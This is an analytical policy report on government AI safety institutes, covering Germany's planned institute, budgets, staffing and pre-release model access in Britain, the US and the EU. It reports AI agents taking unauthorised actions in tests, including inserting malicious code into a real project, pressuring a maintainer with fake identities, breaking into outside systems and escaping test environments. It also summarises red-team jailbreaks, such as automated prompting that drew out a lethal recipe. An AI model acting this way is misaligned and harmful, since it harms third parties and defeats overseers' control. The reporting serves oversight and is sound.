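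The federation instead wants a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that companies could no longer choose their own auditors. An opt-in industry fee would help pay for the system. Companies would find it harder to influence an audit, but the system would do less to limit political pressure, because the government would still oversee the clearinghouse.

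Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, thinks a country cannot take all the politics out of a publicly funded institute and should not try. He argues that how much risk to accept is a political question, but that scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. He recommends stable funding, openness about research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. A fixed term for the director would also be sensible, given what happened at CAISSI in April.

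An institute's own mistakes also need independent review. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Its staff found and disclosed the problem, but a less open institute might have told only its minister. Wählisch wants Germany to set up an independent process for reviewing such serious incidents.

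### Germany's virtual start

Germany opened an institute before settling its permanent form, so it has yet to make most of these choices. The digital and interior ministries jointly set up DE-AISI after the National Security Council's decision of 8 June 2026. Its virtual "nucleus" at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Bundesnetzagentur was at work by early August, according to a digital ministry spokesperson whom Pralle and colleagues cite.

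Two months is fast for a new public body. The government did not need to pass a law, find a building or recruit a director first. The BSI also has staff used to handling classified information, whom a new organisation would lack.

Both hosts can enforce rules against companies, and the Bundesnetzagentur has had its powers under the EU's AI Act since 29 July. Pralle and colleagues describe how this could put off a developer. A company considering voluntarily giving DE-AISI confidential information about a model may worry that the Bundesnetzagentur will use it to ask the European Commission to take enforcement action. The company might then share nothing, although access to such information is one of the reasons for having an institute.

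They suggest that DE-AISI pass the two authorities only general findings that do not identify a developer. Wählisch worries about the opposite failure, in which researchers find a serious threat and nobody acts. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, and when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the European AI Office must get involved.

Both concerns are reasonable, but a complete barrier would satisfy only the first. A workable compromise would be to share general findings routinely, and developer-specific findings only when a threat passes a published threshold. Companies would then know the terms before they handed anything over. Some might still refuse, but it would be hard to defend a rule that stopped the institute from reporting an imminent danger.

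### How broad DE-AISI's work should be

The institute's scope was unclear from the beginning. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. Yet dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* reported in June that the government wanted the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks. The announcement of 31 August added the task of sharing security findings with business and civil society.

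Germany's digital industry association, in Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), wants a narrow remit. It would have the institute study four dangers that frontier models pose to national security:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- loss of control;
- mass manipulation.

Bitkom would leave employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. It would also exclude competitiveness and data centres from the institute's remit, partly to help the institute resist political capture.

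Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) favour a much broader institute. They would have it cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and law enforcement.

For the first few years, Bitkom's case for a narrow scope is stronger than DFKI's for a broad one. Bitkom does have an obvious interest in an institute that does not regulate, because its members include nearly all the large global technology companies. But Germany already has authorities for data protection and consumer protection, while it has little capacity of its own to test frontier models. A small institute that took on DFKI's whole list would spend much of its time on questions that other bodies can answer. The government should state explicitly that the institute will not regulate, because developers will find it hard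 to trust an institute whose remit may later expand into regulation.

### The argument for a state-owned company

The legal form is also open. Pralle and colleagues argue for a GmbH, a private limited company, owned solely by the federal government. Its task would remain public, but the organisation would follow company law.

Their main reason is hiring. A German rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* generally bars federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2023 law lets the federal innovation agency SPRIND, which is also a GmbH, decide for itself to pay more when there are compelling reasons, so that it can conclude contracts quickly in a competitive field.

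The same law lets SPRIND manage 30% of its annual federal allocation itself and carry that money into later years, whereas German agencies normally receive money for a single year. This flexibility would help an institute whose plans can change within weeks when a new model appears.

A GmbH does not automatically have these freedoms. SPRIND has them because parliament wrote them into a law, and DE-AISI would need such a law too. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly, with a law to follow that would exempt it from the pay rule and, in the medium term, give it access to classified material. The company would then start without the pay exemption, which is the main reason for choosing a GmbH. It might also have worse access to classified material than the present nucleus at the BSI.

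A GmbH would not be independent of the government either, because the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the executive director and could issue instructions. This power would keep the company accountable to elected politicians, but a minister could also use it to suppress a finding. The company's articles of association could forbid instructions about the content of evaluations while leaving the government in control of the budget and general priorities.

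Bitkom also wants one ministry clearly in charge, preferably the digital ministry, with the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved. A single lead would speed up decisions, which matters when an institute may have only days to test a model. The present arrangement of two ministries and two authorities could become slow once the work grows.

Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law body could be as flexible. If parliament must pass a special law in either case, it could perhaps write similar exceptions for an ordinary agency. The GmbH has the advantage of a working German example. By late October the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

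### Berlin, at least for the first phase

More politicians got involved in the choice of location than in the choice of legal form. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, which has DFKI, the CISPA cybersecurity centre and branch offices of both the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. Its minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, offered help with the rent. Bavaria wanted Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt.

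The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to ministries. Pralle and colleagues think the same reasoning favours Berlin for the second phase. Advisers who discuss classified material at short notice need to be near the people they advise, and the foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin on similar grounds. But Germany has a long tradition of spreading federal institutions across the country, which may count for more when the institute has more jobs to offer. Saarland's economy minister has said the state will try again to host the institute in the second phase.

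## Setting the budget and hiring staff

Germany has chosen a city for its institute but has not yet set a long-term budget. When it does, the figure may be hard to compare with other countries' budgets, because governments tend to announce the largest figure available, which may cover several years, include money for other bodies, or count computing power that the institute shares with universities.

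### Why announced sums mislead

In its 2025 spending review, the British government promised the UK AISI £240 million, out of £2 billion for its national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Readers could mistake either figure for the institute's annual budget. DSIT (2025), then the institute's host department, later published yearly budgets of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

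The £240 million was a four-year total, and it came to less per year than the institute already had. According to a footnote, the money was meant to "maintain current operations". If inflation runs at 2% a year, the final year's £60 million will buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first year.

Other figures are harder to trace. A New York Times article, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), puts the institute's government backing at £360 million but doesn't give the period this covers. The match with the £240 million plus another £120 million that the government announced in October 2026 is a coincidence, because the article appeared in May.

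Counting access to computing power as funding can distort a budget figure even more. The AI Security Institute's website lists a budget of £66 million a year (the 2025/26 figure) and separately mentions priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Adding the two would overstate the annual budget more than twentyfold.

Companies' contributions in kind cause similar confusion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from the UK AISI, but a government could fund an institute in the same way. The credits save the laboratory money only if it would otherwise have bought them, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value.

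### What the extra £120 million could mean

The same Treasury announcement, of 24 October 2026, promised the UK AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It gave no period for this funding, although other items in the package had one. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the AI Economics Institute will receive £23 million over three years.

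The government has not stated the period over which it will spend the £120 million, so the safest description of the institute's budget is "£60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period". Spending it all in one year would triple that year's budget to £180 million, while spreading it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030 would make the annual budget £100 million.

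The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists this money separately from the institute's, so the two sums should not be combined, even though the unit's work sounds close to the institute's.

### Putting the figures on the same basis

Comparing institutes' budgets takes five steps:

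1. Find the institute's own line in an official spending table, and leave out any programme around it.
2. Divide a total that covers several years by the number of years.
3. Leave out shared computing and company credits for every country, or include them for every country.
4. Convert the annual figures into one currency at rates from the same period.
5. Divide by the country's population, and separately by the institute's number of technical employees.

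The table below converts British figures at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by the conversion of £120 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Populations are rounded to 70 million for the United Kingdom, 340 million for the United States and 42 million for Canada. "Not established" marks a missing figure, which the government has not necessarily kept secret.

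| Institute | Sum in local currency | Annual figure in US dollars | Per head | Per technical employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2026/27, without the October addition | £60 million a year | $80 million | $1.15 | At most $800,000 |
| CAISSI, current allocation | $10 million a year | $10 million | 3 cents | Not established |
| CAISSI, under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | $20 million | 6 cents | Not established |
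| CAISSI, under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year | $100 million | 29 cents | Not established |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | About $7 million | 17 cents | Not established |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, period not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Japan, South Korea and India | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

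The Associated Press story on ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That ratio matches the British baseline of £60 million, so the comparison seems to leave out the extra £120 million from October. If that extra money covers three years, the American budget is about one-thirteenth of the British one.

The American figures also differ in legal status. Congress authorises spending in one law and appropriates the money in another, and an agency can spend only what has been appropriated. H.R. 9363, the bill to give the center a statutory basis, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. For 2026, Roll Call reports, Congress had appropriated "up to" $10 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew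 it because nobody could yet say how much the center needed.

The Canadian figure comes from the 2024 federal budget, before the institute opened, and later budgets may have changed it. The Australian figure of A$29.9 million dates from the institute's announcement in November 2025. The blog hey.paris reports it without saying how many years it is for, and says the institute's first job advertisements covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence operations and wider systemic risks. That is a lot of work for the money even if it is all for one year, and over four years it would come to about A$7.5 million a year.

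The Japanese, South Korean and Indian institutes all belong to larger organisations or programmes. An analyst would have to separate each institute's budget from its host's, and decide how to count staff, buildings and laboratories that the host already pays for. An institute that uses its host's resources will look cheaper than one that pays for its own, although taxpayers may be spending just as much.

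Spending per head is a fair measure of how much a country cares about the work, but a poor measure of what its institute can do. Total annual spending is the better guide to that. Testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons costs roughly the same in Ottawa as in Washington, so a small country has to spend more per head to run the same tests.

### How many people, and how many are technical

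In autumn 2023 the British taskforce that became the UK AISI had 14 researchers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Less than three years later, DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) put the institute's technical staff at more than 100, about seven times that number.

The technical share of its staff is less clear. The Star's article gives a total of roughly 100 employees, but that leaves almost no room for the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams, so the journalist probably meant technical staff only. Institutes should publish both their total and technical headcounts, because one with 30 engineers among its 100 employees can test far fewer models than one with 100 engineers.

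If the British institute paid 100 technical employees £145,000 each, the top of its advertised range, they would cost about £16.7 million a year with employer pension contributions but before payroll taxes. That is 28% of its £60 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, grants to outside researchers, contractors, equipment and any computing the institute buys. A government that budgets only for salaries will therefore leave its researchers unable to run many experiments.

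At the British level of spending per technical employee, the American center's $10 million would support only about 12 people. This figure is an illustration, not the center's actual headcount, and the center can also draw on NIST's existing laboratories.

### Paying and recruiting specialists

The UK AI Security Institute pays more than the civil service normally would by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary base salary. Its *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement from September 2026 offered £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The post is outside the pay framework that the civil service uses for digital and data jobs.

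The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary, so the allowance costs the government less than an equal rise in base pay. The allowance also lets the institute raise pay for scarce skills without changing the grades of other civil servants. But top researchers get no employer pension contribution on nearly half of their pay.

Even the highest salary is far below what AI companies offer. The Star reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some called a government "tour of duty". The institute competes by offering early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, and time and money for learning. A small country could copy most of this, but it can offer early access only if developers agree.

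Recruitment rules can matter as much as pay. The British institute's advertisement invites applicants of any nationality, but the institute says only that it "may" be able to hire them. All recruits need basic security clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a higher level. Applicants must first pass several interviews and a technical assessment. Those with offers from companies may not wait that long, so a new institute should let people start on unclassified work while they wait for higher clearance. DSIT also created a team to find AI specialists for government and ran an Expert Exchange Programme to bring in people from outside.

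Germany would need an exemption from its federal pay rule to match these salaries. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would cap how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it after acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

A fixed cap on hiring is a poor way to control costs. The budget already limits how many people the center can hire, and a cap that looks generous for a $20 million center could be far too low if Congress later provides $100 million. If legislators worry that the center will use special hiring rules for ordinary jobs, they could require it to report each year which posts it filled that way.

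### When staff come from the companies

Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, works alongside former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute could hardly do its job without them, but they may have friends at a company whose model they are testing, own shares in it, or later take a job there.

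Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. A strict rule requiring staff to sell their shares will therefore put off some good candidates, particularly younger ones who have most of their savings in a former employer. An institute could let them sell later and keep them away from that company's models until they do.

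Secondments are more difficult. A secondee works at the institute temporarily while still employed elsewhere, and the other employer may keep paying the salary. The British job advertisement mentions secondments but does not name the employers that send people. Secondees from a university or an intelligence agency raise few problems, but one from an AI developer might see a rival's confidential model before returning to the company, and would have a personal reason not to embarrass it.

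An institute that needs engineers from AI developers could have them build shared testing tools and keep them out of evaluations of particular models. It also needs rules for staff who leave, since someone finishing a "tour of duty" may well join a company whose models they have tested. A waiting period of a few months would help, though a long one would make recruitment harder. Publishing a register of staff interests and recording who stepped aside from each evaluation would be more useful, because outsiders could then check whether the rules work.

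### What more money has bought

The British record is the strongest case for a larger budget. By July 2026 the UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. It also released Inspect, free evaluation software that other governments, companies and academics use, and it has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

The institute's size also lets it work quickly. In April 2026 it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. In another case, its red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. Such work requires people who can drop other projects, and an institute with a dozen researchers can rarely spare them.

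Money is only part of the explanation. The institute has also had support from successive prime ministers and good relations with developers, and its early start helped it to recruit. Even a well-funded institute can be disrupted. When the government decided to break up DSIT in July 2026, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to ensure that the institute kept its momentum, Computer Weekly reports.

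CAISSI has a small budget, but a lack of money does not explain all its problems. The center has lost staff, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its test reports. A larger budget might have helped it keep some of those staff, but would not have prevented the turmoil over its leadership. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer thinks its tester is too weak.

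The clearer sign of underfunding is how small the center's budget is for its tasks. Its remit includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models and voluntary standards, all on $10 million a year. An equal split would give each of those five areas $2 million, enough for two or three technical employees at the British level of spending. Congress could reasonably either fund all of these tasks or assign the center fewer.

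## Getting access to models before release

To test models, an institute needs access to them as well as money and staff. Once a developer has released a model, the institute can use it like any other customer. Testing a model before release, known as pre-deployment testing, requires either the developer's agreement or a legal power to demand access. Testing at this stage lets the developer strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch before anyone has misused the model.

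### What access can mean

An institute that reports "access" to a model may have any of the arrangements in the table, which differ greatly in what the institute can learn about the model.

| What the institute gets | What it can find out | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, through a chat window or programming interface | How the product behaves, and whether testers can get past its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
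| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who had got past them | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
| The weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training | Whether retraining can undo the safeguards, and what happens inside the model as it works | How the developer trained and used the model |
| Internal documents, such as training records, logs and the company's own test results | Problems the company already knows about, and how it uses the model before release | Anything nobody wrote down |
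| Interviews with staff | Doubts and near misses that the documents leave out | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |

Much red-teaming requires only ordinary access to a model. When one AI system refused to help the UK AISI's red team make a lethal mixture, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. The Star reports that the system eventually listed the materials and equipment and gave a recipe. A company might well block a customer who did this, so the developer's consent helps even when testers need only ordinary access.

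A refusal shows that the safeguards worked, but the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure that knowledge, and Anthropic describes using such a version as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AISI made 122 test runs with seven models on two imitation corporate networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model running without its safety filters, put pressure on a real open-source maintainer. Testers with the ordinary version might never have seen this, because the filters could have stopped the model first.

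Access to a model's weights allows the most thorough technical tests, but weights are also what a spy would most want to steal. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AISI, said in October 2026 that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from taking their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An institute that keeps copies of the weights creates a second target for theft. It should ask for weights only when a test needs them, and could run that test on the developer's premises. Open-weight models do not raise this problem.

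Evaluators can learn things from documents and interviews that they cannot learn by testing the model. A recent example involves METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rather than a government institute. After Claude models broke into three outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Data-protection law applies if the transcripts contain personal data. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent.

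Even this much access does not determine what the public learns. On 30 November the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). An institute should therefore agree in advance what it may publish and on what grounds a company can object.

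### What voluntary agreements promise

Voluntary agreements are often memoranda of understanding, which set out in writing what two parties intend to do and which a court would not normally enforce. The American institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST said at the time that the memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. In 2026 Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI also agreed to give US officials early access for national security testing, according to *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026).

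The UK AISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to Reuters journalist Paul Sandle. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). In April, the institute found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

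A promise of "access to major new models" is so vague that a company could honour it by sending the institute a version two days before launch with all safeguards in place. A more useful memorandum would specify which version the institute gets, how many working days it has for testing, who may see the results, and how much notice either side must give before ending the arrangement.

Without a notice period, a company can end an agreement by not sending its next model. Outsiders may not find out, because the British government does not say which models its institute is testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament. Secrecy before a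 launch protects a company's plans, but the government could confirm afterwards whether the institute had tested the model.

### How American officials interrupted British testing

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreign users' access to American AI models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. Four days later a member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

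According to two people who spoke to CNBC, the administration also began that month to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. CNBC's article appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

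In early July, academics told Parliament that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The next day, the Commons science committee warned that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that it was the first major model to launch without going through the institute, and that comparable American organisations had received access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic had not explained its decision. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before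 its public release.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The office's head, Sean Cairncross, is one of the two White House officials to whom CAISSI's senior staff were due to report. An administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model from an American company.

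A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, but Anthropic had already said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that only American organisations could use it. The company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

The request came to light two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also links the request to these models. If the UK AISI had not tested them by launch day, restoring its access later could not make up for the missed pre-release testing.

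On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan, by then the AI minister. Butcher writes that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, American developers can now share models early without getting into trouble with the administration. They are not obliged to do so. Access did return in practice, since the institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as described in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

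Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, since 40 days passed between its launch and the news of the reversal. Butcher describes the American request as an order that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If that is right, the White House must have acted by 1 September, more than three weeks before the public heard of it.

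The American security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose unpatched systems, and giving American defenders a short head start would do Britain little harm. But the policy seems to have had no published time limit, and the American center has a small budget and has lost staff. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. A rule that the US must test first can therefore delay testing by the more capable institute.

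### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding access to them. The main powers come from four articles of the act:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either to check compliance when that information is not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts, and can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
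- Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

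This goes much further than a memorandum, since a company that refuses faces consequences. But it does not establish pre-deployment testing. Providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An institute with a good voluntary agreement may therefore get access to a model earlier than the Commission does.

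The Commission's first reported moves concern this boundary. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission could reply that the harm happened in the outside world, and the dispute may settle how early in a model's development the Commission's powers begin.

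### The House of Commons committee's ten gaps

The United Kingdom has no equivalent powers, and in the autumn a committee of MPs examined what that means for safety. On 13 October the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the UK AISI, and finally the institute itself, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

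The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but finds ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety:

1. no definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to require access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
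5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights;
9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A power to require access would solve only the first problem. The institute could test every model on time and still be unable to delay a launch, so the seventh gap matters as much as the second.

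Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the committee of MPs described these firms as outside the UK's jurisdiction. It therefore wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety, as well as domestic measures such as a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

Labour had promised something similar before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, committed the party to "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, in a letter of 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ministers were less definite than the manifesto had been. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was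 keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

At the Labour conference, however, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. The argument also has little bearing on access, because the models the UK AISI needs to test come mainly from abroad.

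Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the government's first substantial response to the committee's concerns on 30 November, when he set out four principles for AI. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Experts inside a company could see documents and speak to staff, which would go well beyond testing a finished model. Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report.

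In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The statement sets out no power to require access. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, covers cyber security and attack reporting in essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and would not give the UK AISI a right to test models. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a formal response is due by about 18 January 2027.

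### Outside auditors under the American accord

The United States has chosen another voluntary arrangement, which now has deadlines. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

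An auditor could get the kinds of access an institute finds hardest to obtain, including internal records and conversations with staff. But the company hires the auditor, which is a weakness. A government institute can also compare several developers' models and draw on classified information about threats, which a private auditor usually cannot do. Auditors would complement CAISSI's tests, but a government should not treat them as a replacement.

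Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of campaign groups had asked the Senate to make audits mandatory as well as independent. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments reach. The administration has since used some firmer language. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents, The Straits Times reports, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not.

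It has also been unclear what "voluntary" means in American policy. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risks opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company that has seen the government impose export controls at very short notice may not feel free to refuse a request. Formal powers would at least come with published conditions and a route of appeal.

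### Whether to rely on goodwill

The case for a non-regulatory institute is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. Britain's record supports this, since companies have let the UK AISI run some of their models without safeguards. A regulator could demand the same versions, but a reluctant company might hand over only the legal minimum and contest the rest.

Developers have also remained willing to cooperate after some criticism. In August the institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, but the American request explains that better than resentment does.

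Critics argue that goodwill does not guarantee access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 launch that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called any British AI strategy that relies on the UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset. The September episode partly supports his view. The institute had kept good relations with the companies but lost access because a third party objected.

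However, a British access law might not have helped in that case. Such a law would most naturally apply to models intended for release in the United Kingdom, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A broader law covering every developer that does business in Britain would have forced Anthropic to choose between the British and American governments, and it would probably have followed the American one. The EU has had a similar difficulty. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

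A legal duty would be more useful when a company wants to sell a model widely without letting anyone test it first. The best arrangement for a large market is probably to keep the institute non-regulatory and give a minister or regulator a reserve power to require access. The law should require access to a version without safeguards and set a minimum testing period, so that companies cannot comply by giving only token access. Little would change for companies that already cooperate.

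Britain would still need an agreement with the US government. If American officials insist on testing a model first, the two governments could test it jointly or agree a time limit after which the developer may share it with the UK AISI. Small countries have less bargaining power because a developer can launch there later or not at all. They may gain more from an agreement to see a larger partner's test results than from their own access law.

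Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK AISI should also depend less on early access. It could help private testing firms develop, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research how to identify and trace AI agents. This would give the institute useful work if early access were interrupted again. These activities would not replace pre-deployment testing, because an institute that sees a model only after launch can warn the public about a problem but cannot help the developer fix it before release.

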